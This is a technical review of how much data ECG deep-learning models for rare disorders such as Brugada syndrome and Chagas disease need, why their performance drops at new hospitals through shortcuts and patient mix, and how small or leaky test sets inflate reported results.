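Riley and colleagues built the formula for regression, where researchers can list the few parameters counted by p before they start. A network has no such list, and using its number of weights as p gives far too large a sample size. At the same S and R², a million weights would require about 85 million people, yet networks of that size learn useful patterns from far fewer. The network's design and stopping training early both limit the patterns it can fit, so its weights do not act as a million independent choices. The review *Learning from drops* (2026) also lists the strength of the signal and the learning method among the factors that determine a model's effective complexity. There is no accepted way to convert these factors into a number of patients, according to *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models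 on health data* (2026).

The available evidence suggests that neural networks usually need more patients than regression. Riley and colleagues cite a simulation study which found that machine-learning methods could need more than ten times as many cases per predictor as logistic regression, and were sometimes unstable even with more than 200 cases per predictor.

In *Comparison of discrimination and calibration performance of ECG-based machine learning models*, Baj, Gandin and colleagues (2023) measured how sample size affected predictions of who would develop atrial fibrillation within five years. Using recordings from a hospital in Trieste, they compared a convolutional network that read the raw ECG traces with two simpler models that used standard measurements such as heart rate and the QT interval. The network did worse than the simpler models on small samples, where its AUC was below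 0.70. It overtook them only at around 10,000 ECGs, with an AUC of 0.75, and reached 0.80 at 150,000. The simpler models barely improved with more data and finished at 0.74 and 0.68.

About one ECG in eight came from a person who later developed atrial fibrillation, so 10,000 ECGs included roughly 1,250 positive examples, seven times as many as the Zhongshan Brugada set. This comparison exaggerates the Brugada set's disadvantage, because ECGs show only faint signs of future atrial fibrillation, and a network should need fewer examples to learn a visible pattern like Brugada's.

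Baj and colleagues also tested discarding non-cases until the groups are equal in size, as the Turin researchers did with their Brugada patients. In Trieste, this did not improve the AUC of any model at any sample size. It also made the network's probabilities much less accurate, raising the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.014 to 0.17.

Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-II*, trained a network to recognise 66 ECG diagnoses on datasets of 1,000 to 1,050,000 Brazilian patients, with three runs at each size. Performance rose steeply up to about 15,000 patients and slowly after that. The three runs differed most at the smallest sizes, as expected if variance were the problem. With 15,000 patients, the average AUC across the diagnoses was 0.951, close to the 0.978 reached with the full collection of about two million. The gap was much larger for average precision,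 which reflects how many of the flagged ECGs really have the diagnosis, at 0.410 against 0.561. Abreu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare diagnoses, which still have too few examples when common ones have plenty.

A method can need less data if more knowledge is built into it. *Robust screening of atrial fibrillation with distribution classification* (2025) reports consistent results after training on 50 to 100 positive examples. Atrial fibrillation makes the heartbeat irregular, which is easy to describe in advance, whereas the Brugada pattern depends on subtle features of shape that specialists disagree about.

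The source of extra recordings also matters. *QTcNet* (2025), a network that estimates the QTc, was trained on two ECG collections, one of which ran out before the other. As the developers kept adding recordings from the larger collection, the network improved only on that collection, and its average error on ECGs measured by experts began to rise. They went back to using equal numbers from each.

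### A network trained on 44 Brugada patients

Saleh and colleagues deliberately created a shortage of training data to test its effect on a Brugada model and find which remedies helped. They started with the Zhongshan set of 704 ECGs: 176 Brugada, 176 right bundle branch block and 352 normal. All the Brugada patients had shown a type 1 pattern at some time, spontaneously or after a drug, but some of the ECGs in the set showed other forms. The researchers grouped the right bundle branch block and normal ECGs as non-cases, which gave three non-cases for every case.

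Saleh and colleagues trained on a quarter of their data, 176 patients, 44 of whom had Brugada syndrome, and tested on the rest. Most studies train on the larger part. They reduced the signals to 100 measurements a second, rescaled their amplitude and cut them into one-second segments, one per heartbeat. The network received 1,200 numbers per beat, 100 from each of the 12 leads. They kept each patient's beats together in either the training set or the test set.

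By the regression formula, a training set of 176 people can support about 14 predictor parameters, assuming an optimistic R² of 0.5. Riley and colleagues' limit on optimism would cut that to about eight. The network had ten blocks of convolutional layers, and therefore far more parameters than either figure.

The baseline model, trained on these patients alone, had an accuracy of 92.2% and an AUC of 0.962 on the held-back patients. A model that never flagged anyone would be right about 75% of the time here. Specificity was 97.9%, but sensitivity was only 76.2%, so the baseline missed nearly a quarter of the cases. These figures appear to count heartbeats rather than patients, since no whole number of the 132 Brugada patients in the test gives 76.2%.

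Saleh and colleagues also repeated the training on different divisions of the data, a procedure called cross-validation. The average AUC was 0.946, with a standard deviation of 0.061. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, a spread that wide means at least one division gave a value below 0.9. The patients all came from one hospital, and the method was the same each time.

With 80% of the data used for training, or about 141 Brugada patients, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 96.6%, the AUC came close to 1, and results varied less between splits of the data. The comparison is partly uncertain because the test set also changed, leaving only about 35 Brugada patients to test on, but more training data would be expected to improve results. Pretraining the network on a larger set of other ECGs raised accuracy to 95.4% with 44 Brugada patients but added little with 141.

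### Eighteen versions and 611 mimics

Saleh and colleagues produced 18 versions of the model from the same 44 Brugada patients, varying whether and how they pretrained it and whether they added artificial Brugada heartbeats to the training set. On the held-back Zhongshan patients, accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 95.6%, and every version had a specificity of at least 96%.

The researchers then ran all 18 on 611 ECGs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, chosen because they can be mistaken for Brugada syndrome. Of these, 200 showed right bundle branch block, 200 showed early repolarisation (a usually harmless rise at the start of the ST segment), 200 came from heart attacks affecting the front of the heart, and 11 came from people with abnormally thick heart muscle. None counted as a Brugada case, so any Brugada flag was a false alarm.

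False alarms ranged from 8 to 418. The table shows six of the 18 versions. Its percentages are calculated from the counts because some of the printed ones are wrong.

| Version | Internal accuracy | Internal sensitivity | Mimics wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 92.2% | 76.2% | 157 (26%) |
| Pretrained on labelled Zhongshan ECGs | 95.4% | 85.7% | 122 (20%) |
| The same, with artificial beats | 95.6% | 88.1% | 418 (68%) |
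| Pretrained on labelled ECGs from PTB-XL, a public collection | 92.4% | 77.0% | 362 (59%) |
| The same, with artificial beats | 93.5% | 79.3% | 45 (7%) |
| Pretrained on unlabelled Zhongshan ECGs by a method called MoCo-V2 | 90.0% | 71.3% | 8 (1%) |

The version with the best internal accuracy raised the most false alarms, flagging two-thirds of the mimics, and the version with the worst internal accuracy raised the fewest. Across all 18 versions, the rank correlation between internal accuracy and false alarms is about 0.25, too weak to distinguish from no relationship in a group this small.

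The differences in false alarms are too large to be sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way with 611 ECGs. No single design choice explains them either. Adding artificial beats raised false alarms from 122 to 418 in the version pretrained on Zhongshan labels but cut them from 362 to 45 in the version pretrained on PTB-XL. The Zhongshan version's internal AUC was 0.981 with and without the artificial beats, so it did not reflect the increase in false alarms.

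Right bundle branch block gives the clearest comparison between Zhongshan and Vanderbilt, because the training set included examples of it. The baseline wrongly flagged 2.1% of non-cases at Zhongshan. A third of those non-cases were right bundle branch block, so even if every error fell on that condition, its false-positive rate would be only about 6%. At Vanderbilt, the baseline wrongly flagged 58 of 200 right bundle branch block examples (29%), and the version with the best internal accuracy wrongly flagged 131 (66%).

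The test was seriously limited because it included no Brugada patients, so a model that never flagged anyone would have had a perfect result. The version with only 8 false alarms also had one of the lowest sensitivities at Zhongshan, and nobody knows how many Brugada patients it would have missed at Vanderbilt. Saleh and colleagues also did not choose new thresholds for the Vanderbilt ECGs. Different equipment could have raised all of a model's scores, in which case a higher threshold might have removed many false alarms while still catching the cases. Checking that, or calculating an AUC for Vanderbilt, would require ECGs from Brugada patients there.

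The rates would also be lower among ordinary patients, whose ECGs look less like Brugada syndrome than these do. Because the researchers tested only the versions trained on 44 Brugada patients, the study does not directly show whether more training cases would have narrowed the range.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a general explanation of why models with similar test scores can behave very differently on other data. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, such as 3 and 7 or 6 and 4, and the equation gives no reason to prefer one of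 them. A training procedure likewise returns one of many good models for arbitrary reasons, such as the random numbers it starts from.

A Brugada model might learn either of two rules. Rule A flags an ECG only if it shows the full type 1 pattern, including the coved shape. Rule B flags any ECG with a raised ST segment in V1 or V2. The two rules will score about the same if the only non-cases in the data are normal ECGs and right bundle branch block, which seldom raise the ST segment in those leads. A heart attack affecting the front of the heart does raise it there, so at a hospital that treats heart attacks, rule B would flag many patients that rule A would not. The Zhongshan training set contained no group of heart attacks or early repolarisation, so training on it did little to favour one rule over the other.

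A small dataset makes this worse because each patient is a chance to rule out a wrong rule, and 44 cases give only 44 chances. But size is only part of the problem. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in medical imaging, health records and language processing, including in systems built to commercial standards. Thousands more normal ECGs from Zhongshan would not separate rule A from rule B, but a few dozen ECGs from heart attacks might.

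Looking at which parts of the ECG a model uses may not reveal the difference either. Saleh and colleagues estimated how much each lead contributes to a score and found that V1 was among the three most influential leads for 89% of the Brugada ECGs and V2 for 60%. Cardiologists look at these leads too, but a model following rule B would also use them.

Underspecification is different from learning a shortcut that is built into the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks predicted the label so well that a model had to use them to get the best possible score, so any model trained on those images would tend to share the fault. With underspecification, a model that uses the right signs can score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Tests on several identically trained models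 can distinguish the two causes, because a built-in shortcut makes the models fail in the same way, while underspecification makes them fail to different degrees.

The 18 Brugada versions fit the second description, but not strictly. D'Amour and colleagues' strict definition covers models of the same type, trained on the same data, that differ only in arbitrary details. Saleh and colleagues varied the pretraining data and the artificial beats, so their models could have differed for reasons that were not arbitrary. Their results do show that internal scores failed to predict how the models behaved on the mimics. To learn how far chance alone can change the number of false alarms, someone would have to train one version many times from different random starting points.

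D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a particular behaviour that an ordinary test set cannot reveal. Testing on the Vanderbilt mimics is one example. Another kind of stress test changes a recording in a way that should not affect the diagnosis, such as adding a little baseline drift, and checks whether the model's score changes. This kind suits rare disorders because it needs no new patients, so researchers could run it on the Brugada ECGs they already have.

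Researchers can also use the disagreement between models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined several types of medical image, including X-rays, breast ultrasounds and pictures of blood cells, and found that equally accurate models gave conflicting answers for some patients. If a hospital uses only one of these models, the answer those patients get depends on which one it chose. Combining several models, and giving no answer when they disagreed, reduced the conflicts and improved accuracy. A Brugada clinic could send patients to a specialist when the models disagree. But the method cannot catch a mistake that all the models share, such as labelling a heart attack as Brugada syndrome because they all learned rule B.

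## Why performance falls at another hospital

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital even if it learned from enough patients to average out chance patterns. One cause is a shortcut, a feature such as the make of the ECG machine that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Another is that patients at the new hospital may have milder or less typical signs than those in the training data. The Vanderbilt mimic test could not separate these causes because its ECGs involved both equipment and conditions that were new to the model.

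### Shortcuts

Researchers seldom find enough cases and controls for a rare disorder in one place, so the cases often come from a specialist clinic and the controls from a general archive or public collection. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicts the diagnosis, and a network can lower its training loss by using it.

Even a partial link between hospital and diagnosis can inflate a model's measured performance. Suppose that hospital A supplied 90 Brugada cases and 10 controls, and hospital B supplied 10 cases and 90 controls. A model that recognised only the hospital would reach an AUC of 0.90, because it would rank the case above the control in the 81% of case–control pairs where the case comes from A and the control from B, and would be right half the time in the 18% where both come from the same hospital. Testing the model on held-back patients from A and B would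 also give an AUC of about 0.90, but at a third hospital it would perform no better than chance.

Shortcuts of this kind are well known in medical imaging. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists examples including the hospital that took a chest X-ray, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, and chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing certain lung conditions. Differences in image resolution can also act as shortcuts, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026). Networks trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans have used signs of the patient's sex and race that no radiologist would notice, so checking recordings by eye is a poor safeguard.

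### The Turin source audit

In a Brugada dataset from Turin, the source of the ECGs was an unusually strong clue of this kind. In the master's thesis *Automated Detection of Brugada Syndrome Type 3 from 12-Lead ECGs*, Rauf (2026) trained a network to recognise the type 3 pattern, a faint form in which the ST segment rises by less than two millimetres. The 63 Brugada ECGs came from a hospital machine that stored them digitally, while the 174 controls were paper ECGs that software had converted into signals.

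An ECG trace should be nearly flat just before the QRS complex, so most of the variation there is noise. In lead V1, the variance of this stretch was 0.00276 square millivolts in the controls' paper ECGs and 0.00007 in the digital Brugada ECGs, a 40-fold difference. The typical noise was therefore about 0.05 millivolts in the controls and 0.008 in the Brugada group. A network could have separated the groups fairly well by classifying every clean trace as Brugada syndrome.

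Rauf checked whether the network was doing this. Its scores correlated with the noise level, with a coefficient of 0.20 in V1 and up to 0.33 in V2. Rescaling every trace to the same overall spread lowered the AUC by only 0.016, and Rauf concluded that the network relied mainly on the shape of the heartbeat and used the noise as a secondary clue. Dividing each lead by the standard deviation of its own noise then cut the 40-fold difference to 1.84-fold. After this correction, accuracy in one of the five test divisions fell from 95.7% to 87.2%, and Rauf attributes the higher figure to the noise. But average accuracy rose by three percentage points, and results varied less between divisions.

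The correction has a weakness that does not show up in the ratio of 1.84. Dividing a lead by a number shrinks the heartbeat and the noise by the same factor, so the ratio of noise to heartbeat stays the same. A network could still work out the source from that ratio. Once the noise levels match, a heartbeat of a given voltage is about six times taller in a digital ECG than in a paper one. When Rauf repeated the rescaling test on the corrected data, the AUC changed by only 0.005. This suggests that the network did not depend on absolute height, but rescaling also preserves the ratio of noise to heartbeat, so the test cannot rule out that the network used that ratio.

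Every Brugada ECG in the set is digital and every control is from paper, so more processing would not show how much of the final AUC of 0.939 depends on the source of the recordings. Paper ECGs from Brugada patients, or controls recorded on the Turin machine, would show this. The AUC comes from patients in the same two archives, and Rauf did no external test. The thesis gives the number of Brugada patients as 54 in one place and about 15 to 20 in another.

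### When the patients change

A model free of shortcuts can still do worse at another hospital if the patients there are harder to diagnose. Suppose a Brugada model flags 90% of patients whose ECG shows the type 1 pattern and 20% of those whose ECG does not (both rates are invented). If 80% of the cases in its training hospital show the pattern, its sensitivity there is 76%. Only 77 of the 358 London patients described earlier showed a spontaneous type 1 pattern on their first ECG, so the same model would have a sensitivity of about 35% among them, even with the same equipment.

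Specialist centres tend to collect the clearest cases, because other doctors recognise and refer those. Models for rare disorders therefore often learn from patients who are sicker or more typical than those seen in a screening programme. Preventing the network from identifying the recording device does not correct this difference.

### The PhysioNet Challenge 2025

The best experiment on both causes concerns a different heart condition, caused by Chagas disease. This parasitic infection is spread mostly by insects in South and Central America and affects more than eight million people. Although the disease isn't rare, few ECG recordings come from confirmed cases, because diagnosis needs a blood test and many countries detect fewer than one case in ten. Years after infection, some patients develop Chagas cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle that often shows on the ECG, for instance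 as right bundle branch block.

*Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes the data and results of the 2025 PhysioNet competition, in which teams tried to identify people with Chagas disease from their ECGs. The teams trained models on public recordings from three sources, and the organisers tested the models on recordings that no team had seen.

| Source | Use | ECGs | Chagas label | Median team score |
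|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15%, Brazil | Training | 345,779 | Patients' own reports, about 2% positive | – |
| SaMi-Trop, Brazil | Training | 1,631 | All positive, by blood test | – |
| PTB-XL, Germany | Training | 21,799 | All assumed negative | – |
| REDS-II, Brazil | Hidden validation | 1,419 | Blood test | 0.279 |
| REDS-II, Brazil | Hidden test | 560 | Blood test | 0.275 |
| SaMi-Trop 3, Brazil | Hidden test | 3,854 | Blood test | 0.236 |
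| ELSA-Brasil, Brazil | Hidden test | 13,739 | Blood test | 0.100 |

The score is the share of infected people whom a model ranks in the top 5%, a cutoff chosen because Brazil can give the blood test to roughly 5% of the population. ELSA-Brasil contains 280 infected people, so a median score of 0.100 means that the typical model placed 28 of them in the top 5%, which is 686 people. A random ranking would place 14 there on average, for a score of 0.05.

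In the training data, all the confirmed cases came from Brazil, and all the controls with a trustworthy label came from Germany. According to PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, the Brazilian cases were recorded in 2011 and 2012 at 400 measurements a second, and most lasted 7.3 or 10.2 seconds. The German ECGs were recorded between 1989 and 1996 at 500 measurements a second, and each lasted exactly 10 seconds. A network trained only on these two sources could separate cases from controls perfectly by telling the sources apart, without learning anything about Chagas disease. This would not help it in the test, where every hidden recording came from Brazil.

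The hidden sets help to separate the effects of equipment and patients. When the source stayed the same, the score fell only slightly, from 0.279 to 0.275. Reyna and colleagues attribute this drop to teams tuning their models on the validation scores, which they could obtain up to 15 times. SaMi-Trop 3 has similar patients to REDS-II, many with cardiomyopathy, but different ECG machines and clinical practices, and its median was 15% below the validation score. ELSA-Brasil follows civil servants, most of whom have no symptoms and no known heart disease, and its median was 64% lower. The machines differed there too, but the patients are the more likely explanation for most of the fall.

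The REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 scores are less reliable than the number of recordings suggests. Between a quarter and a half of the original ECGs in these sets came from infected people, compared with 2% in ELSA-Brasil. According to a longer account by Reyna and colleagues, the organisers brought the share down to 2% by making many copies of the controls and altering them with noise, filters and new sampling rates. In the REDS-II test set, 280 control recordings became about 13,440, or 48 versions of each. If a model gave high scores to 14 of the originals, their copies could fill almost all of the top 686 places in its ranking. The 15% difference between REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 could easily reflect a few unusual controls. The fall on ELSA-Brasil is much larger, and that set needed no copies.

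An earlier study, *Screening for Chagas disease from the electrocardiogram using a deep neural network*, allows a more direct check on the role of the patients. Jidling, Gedon and colleagues (2023) trained the network on more than two million Brazilian ECGs, including SaMi-Trop recordings, and tested it on REDS-II and ELSA-Brasil. The AUC was 0.80 on held-back data, 0.68 on REDS-II and 0.59 on ELSA-Brasil. When they counted only patients with cardiomyopathy as cases, the AUC rose to 0.82 on REDS-II and 0.77 on ELSA-Brasil.

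In ELSA-Brasil only 46 of the 280 infected people had cardiomyopathy, compared with 149 of 348 in REDS-II. An overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each group of cases, weighted by group size. The overall AUC in ELSA-Brasil was 0.59 and the AUC for the 46 was 0.77, so the AUC for the other 234 must have been about 0.55, barely better than guessing. If ELSA-Brasil had had the same proportion of cardiomyopathy as REDS-II, its overall AUC would have been about 0.65. The mix of patients thus accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap in AUC between the two sets. This estimate is rough because the 0.77 is based on only 46 people, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.85.

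People with mild or invisible disease are common in practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography Analysis for Diagnosing Chagas Disease* reports a community screening campaign in Bahia, in north-eastern Brazil, which combined a model trained on the same kinds of data with three questions about risk factors such as housing. Of the 112 people who took a blood test, 13 were infected, and 6 of them had a normal ECG. In the SaMi-Trop training set, only about one in six ECGs from infected patients were normal (286 of 1,631). The campaign's model flagged all 13 infected people, but the risk questions may explain much of this result.

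### Training a network to hide the source

Several teams tried to remove the shortcut with domain-adversarial training, which discourages a network from keeping information about where a recording came from. A team at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm used a version called gradient reversal, described in *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Their network has a shared set of layers, the encoder, that turns each ECG into 768 numbers. Two small output layers use those numbers, one to predict the disease and the other to predict which dataset the ECG came from.

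Ordinary training would adjust the encoder to help both predictions. With gradient reversal, the source predictor still learns to name the dataset as well as it can, but the training program flips the sign of its correction before applying it to the encoder. Each encoder weight then changes by

change = −η × (disease gradient − λ × source gradient)

Here η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the reversal. A gradient is the rate at which a loss rises as the weight increases, so a negative gradient means that a slightly larger weight would lower the loss.

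Suppose one weight has a disease gradient of −0.4 and a source gradient of −1.0, and λ is 0.5. Increasing the weight would help to recognise the disease, but would help even more to recognise the dataset. The bracket comes to −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the program reduces the weight slightly. Over many steps the encoder should lose the features that reveal the source and keep those that reveal only the disease. Dong and colleagues raised λ gradually to 0.5 during training and switched off the source predictor when they used the model.

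The method fails when a recording's source determines its disease label. If every case comes from Brazil and every control from Germany, the labels "Chagas" and "Brazilian dataset" apply to exactly the same recordings. A heart feature such as right bundle branch block then helps both predictors, and so does a quirk of the recording machine. If the predictors are identical, so are their gradients. Setting λ to 0.5 then halves the push towards both the heart feature and the quirk, so their relative influence on the encoder doesn't change. Setting λ to 1 cancels both pushes, and the encoder learns nothing.

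Dong and colleagues knew of this problem, because they had left out CODE-15% for its unreliable labels and had only SaMi-Trop cases and PTB-XL controls. They had given all the recordings the same filtering, sampling rate, length and height, but an ordinary two-class network still overfitted quickly. They therefore split each dataset into normal and abnormal ECGs and trained the network on the resulting four classes, which encourages the encoder to keep features of heart disease. But the distinction that matters, between abnormal ECGs with and without Chagas disease, still coincides with the difference in source.

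The model scored 0.824 in cross-validation on the training data but 0.173 on the official test, placing it 31st of 41 ranked teams. Dong and colleagues reported a hidden score of 0.270 in their preprint. The preprint was due before the organisers released the test results, so this score probably comes from the validation set.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the local and hidden scores rest on different mixes of patients. Dong and colleagues trained on 23,430 recordings, of which 1,631 were cases. The top 5% of that list has 1,171 places, enough for at most 72% of the cases, so no model ranking the full list could reach the local score of 0.824. That score must come from a list in which cases made up no more than about 6%, but Dong and colleagues do not explain how they got it. In the hidden sets only 2% of recordings are cases, so a perfect model could fit them all into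 the top 5%. The low hidden scores therefore show a real failure, although the drop of 0.65 isn't a fair measure of it.

Two other teams found ways to keep source and disease apart.

| Team | How the source predictor was trained | Local score | Hidden validation | Hidden test | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH (Dong and colleagues) | Cases from one dataset, controls from another | 0.824 | 0.270 (probably) | 0.173 | 31st |
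| Leeds | Several datasets, the main one with both cases and controls | 0.627 | 0.338 | 0.250 | 7th |
| Darmstadt | Controls only, from two datasets | 0.585 | 0.350 | 0.144 | 35th |

Wang, Syversen and colleagues at Leeds (2025), in *Two-Stage Domain Adversarial Learning to Identify Chagas Disease from ECG*, first trained a model on CODE-15%, which includes people with and without self-reported Chagas disease. They added ECGs from several outside collections, without their diagnoses, only to give the source predictor more variety. They then adjusted the model on the confirmed SaMi-Trop cases and on controls from other sources. Their score on ELSA-Brasil was the best of any team at 0.164, which corresponds to about 46 of the 280 infected people.

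Of the six Leeds versions with a hidden validation score, the one with the lowest local score (0.627) did best on hidden data, and the one with the highest (0.827) did worst, at 0.230. The version that did best froze the encoder during the second stage. That stage took its cases from one source and its controls from others, so an unfrozen encoder could have relearned the differences between datasets. This would explain why the unfrozen versions scored higher locally and lower on hidden data. Wang and colleagues did not enter a version without domain-adversarial training, so their results do not show how much that training contributed.

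The Darmstadt team trained its source predictor only on people labelled as not having Chagas disease, so that it could not use signs of the disease to identify the dataset. *Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Haidamous, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) attributes its poor test result to keeping a pretrained network fixed. The labels may also have hurt the result, because 286 SaMi-Trop patients with normal ECGs were counted as negatives even though blood tests had confirmed their infection. This trained the model to give low scores to the kind of patient common in ELSA-Brasil.

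These three entries differed in many other ways, so their ranks do not show whether domain-adversarial training works. Even the best of the three found fewer than one in six infected people in ELSA-Brasil. The competition's overall winner, which adapted a foundation model (a large network pretrained on very many ECGs), did no better on ELSA-Brasil, scoring 0.125 there and 0.468 on the REDS-II test set.

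### Practical checks

Before training a diagnostic model, researchers can test whether a program can predict a recording's source from its signal. They should use only controls, as the Darmstadt team did, so that signs of the disease cannot help the program. An AUC near 0.5 means the sources are hard to tell apart. A high AUC means a shortcut is available, though not that the diagnostic model uses it, and it may partly reflect differences in age or illness between the two groups of controls. After training, researchers can compare the diagnostic model's scores for controls from different hospitals. If controls from the hospital that supplied most of the cases get higher scores, the model is probably using the source.

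Taking cases and controls from the same source, as Brugada-HUCA does, removes the most obvious shortcuts. When several hospitals contribute, each should supply about the same proportion of cases, or researchers can weight the recordings in training to get the same balance. Otherwise a network can still predict the diagnosis from the hospital, as in the example with 90 cases and 10 controls. Shortcuts can remain even within one hospital. If doctors raise electrodes V1 and V2 mainly for patients with suspected Brugada syndrome, a network can learn to recognise the electrode position instead of the disease.

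Researchers can also train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. An ordinary random split puts patients from every hospital in both the training and the test set, so a shortcut works equally well in both. The hospital left out needs both cases and controls, because with cases alone researchers can measure only sensitivity, and with controls alone, as in the Vanderbilt test, only specificity. For a rare disorder, this requirement may leave only two or three suitable hospitals.

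When the patients differ, researchers can instead report sensitivity separately for typical and mild cases, as Jidling and colleagues did for cardiomyopathy. For Brugada syndrome, the natural groups are patients whose ECG shows a type 1 pattern spontaneously and patients who show it only after a drug. A hospital that knows its proportions of the two groups can then estimate its expected sensitivity with the weighted average from the London example.

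## How small test sets mislead

Tests of models for rare rhythm disorders often include fewer than 100 true cases, and some include fewer than ten. Results from so few people are imprecise even when researchers do everything right, and reporting sensitivity separately for typical and mild cases makes the groups smaller still. Results are also too high if information about the test patients reaches the model, or if researchers keep adjusting the model until it does well on those patients. Even a correct result can mislead a doctor who uses the model where the disease is much rarer than in the test.

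### Confidence intervals

An and colleagues trained a network on Brugada-HUCA and counted its 69 confirmed and 7 atypical cases as positive. They divided the ECGs into ten groups and rotated them between training, validation and testing. The average sensitivity was 0.671, or about 51 of the 76 cases, and the specificity was 0.918.

Another 76 patients from the same hospital would probably give a different sensitivity. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if researchers repeated the study many times. The simplest calculation starts from the standard error, where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of cases:

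standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.671 × 0.329 / 76) = 0.054

The range within 1.96 standard errors of 0.671 is 0.57 to 0.78. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small groups, gives 0.56 to 0.77. Its range contains every true sensitivity for which detecting 51 of 76 cases would be unsurprising. If the true sensitivity were 0.56, the model would detect 42.6 of the 76 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so 51 would be just under 1.96 standard deviations above the average. If it were 0.50, 51 would be three standard deviations above the average, so 0.50 is outside the range.

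The network misses 44 of every 100 patients at the bottom of the interval and 23 at the top. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would require about 340 cases, nearly twice the number in the Zhongshan set, because the margin shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

The interval reflects only the chance variation in which patients entered the dataset, not other sources of uncertainty such as doubtful labels. The network's sensitivity for confirmed Brugada syndrome was 74% if it missed all seven atypical cases and 64% if it caught them all.

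Dividing a dataset into test groups makes the problem easy to see. Casella and colleagues used a graph neural network, which treats the ECG leads as connected points, to predict dangerous events in 137 Brugada patients. They compared four designs, splitting the patients into five groups and testing on each in turn.

| Design | Sensitivity (mean ± standard deviation) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
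| GCN, layout 1 | 0.786 ± 0.097 | 0.756 ± 0.163 | 0.783 ± 0.074 |
| GAT, layout 1 | 0.793 ± 0.070 | 0.687 ± 0.127 | 0.754 ± 0.079 |
| GAT, layout 2 | 0.691 ± 0.144 | 0.729 ± 0.169 | 0.733 ± 0.049 |
| GCN, layout 2 | 0.729 ± 0.197 | 0.572 ± 0.223 | 0.626 ± 0.095 |

(GCN and GAT are two ways of passing information between the leads, and the layouts are two maps of which leads are connected.)

A standard deviation of 0.223 around a mean of 0.572 means that specificity could easily be 0.35 in one group and 0.80 in another. Each group had about 27 patients, roughly 13 of whom had not had an event. With 13 patients, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.14. The rest of the variation may come from the network, which was trained on a different set of patients each time. The AUCs of the top three designs differ by less than one standard deviation, so the table gives little reason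 to prefer any one of them.

A large archive does not help if it contains few cases of the disorder. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) combined two public collections, totalling 66,951 ECGs, to detect the Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern, which appears when an extra electrical pathway activates part of the ventricles early. Only 142 ECGs showed the pattern, and 14 of those were in the final test set. The model's average precision was 0.595, with an interval from 0.346 to 0.854. The table compares its sensitivity with that of two Brugada networks, using Wilson's method for all three.

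| Model | Cases tested | Cases found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues, pretrained on Zhongshan labels | 132 | about 113 | 86% | 79–91% |
| An and colleagues | 76 | about 51 | 67% | 56–77% |
| Altman | 14 | 8 | 57% | 33–79% |

The interval for the Zhongshan network counts each patient once. Saleh and colleagues instead calculated theirs by repeatedly drawing random samples of heartbeats from the test set. The 132 Brugada patients supplied roughly 1,800 beats, and treating these as independent would give a margin of about two points instead of six. That margin is too narrow because beats from the same person add little new information, as the calculation of effective sample size showed. Drawing whole patients at random, with all their beats, would avoid the error.

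Estimates of how well models predict dangerous events are even less precise. The London study of Brugada patients recorded only seven new events. If a model had flagged five of those seven people in advance, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 36% to 92%.

### Patients on both sides of the split

Data leakage occurs when information about the test patients reaches the model during training. The most common form in ECG research comes from cutting long recordings into short pieces and dividing the pieces at random between the training and test sets. A network can then learn to associate a patient's heartbeat with that patient's diagnosis and recognise the same heartbeat in the test set. A network that had learned only to identify individuals would score almost perfectly on such a test but do no better than guessing on new patients.

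Chen, Huang and Feng (2025) report splitting their data this way in *Advancing Long-Tailed Pediatric Arrhythmia Classification with a Novel Contrastive Loss*. They cut recordings from 29 children at the Leipzig Heart Center, taken from the skin and from electrodes inside the heart, into two-second windows. They then used 70% of the windows for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Their network classified the test windows into six rhythm types with 96.22% accuracy.

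If the windows were assigned at random, about 91% of the test windows from a long stretch of steady rhythm had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The network was also almost certainly tested on children whose recordings it had trained on. The accuracy figure is also less impressive because 71% of the recorded time was normal rhythm, so a program that always answered "normal" would have been right about 71% of the time.

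The rarest category, ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm arising in the ventricles), totalled 53 seconds across 12 episodes. That is at most 26 windows, of which about five would have gone into the test set. Chen and colleagues divided the data by window because dividing it by child could have left some rhythms out of the training or test set. They acknowledge that this may have made their results too optimistic and call for tests on separate children. They did not run such a test, so the size of any inflation is unknown. One compromise would have been to test the model on common rhythms from held-out children and describe the rare rhythms without giving an accuracy.

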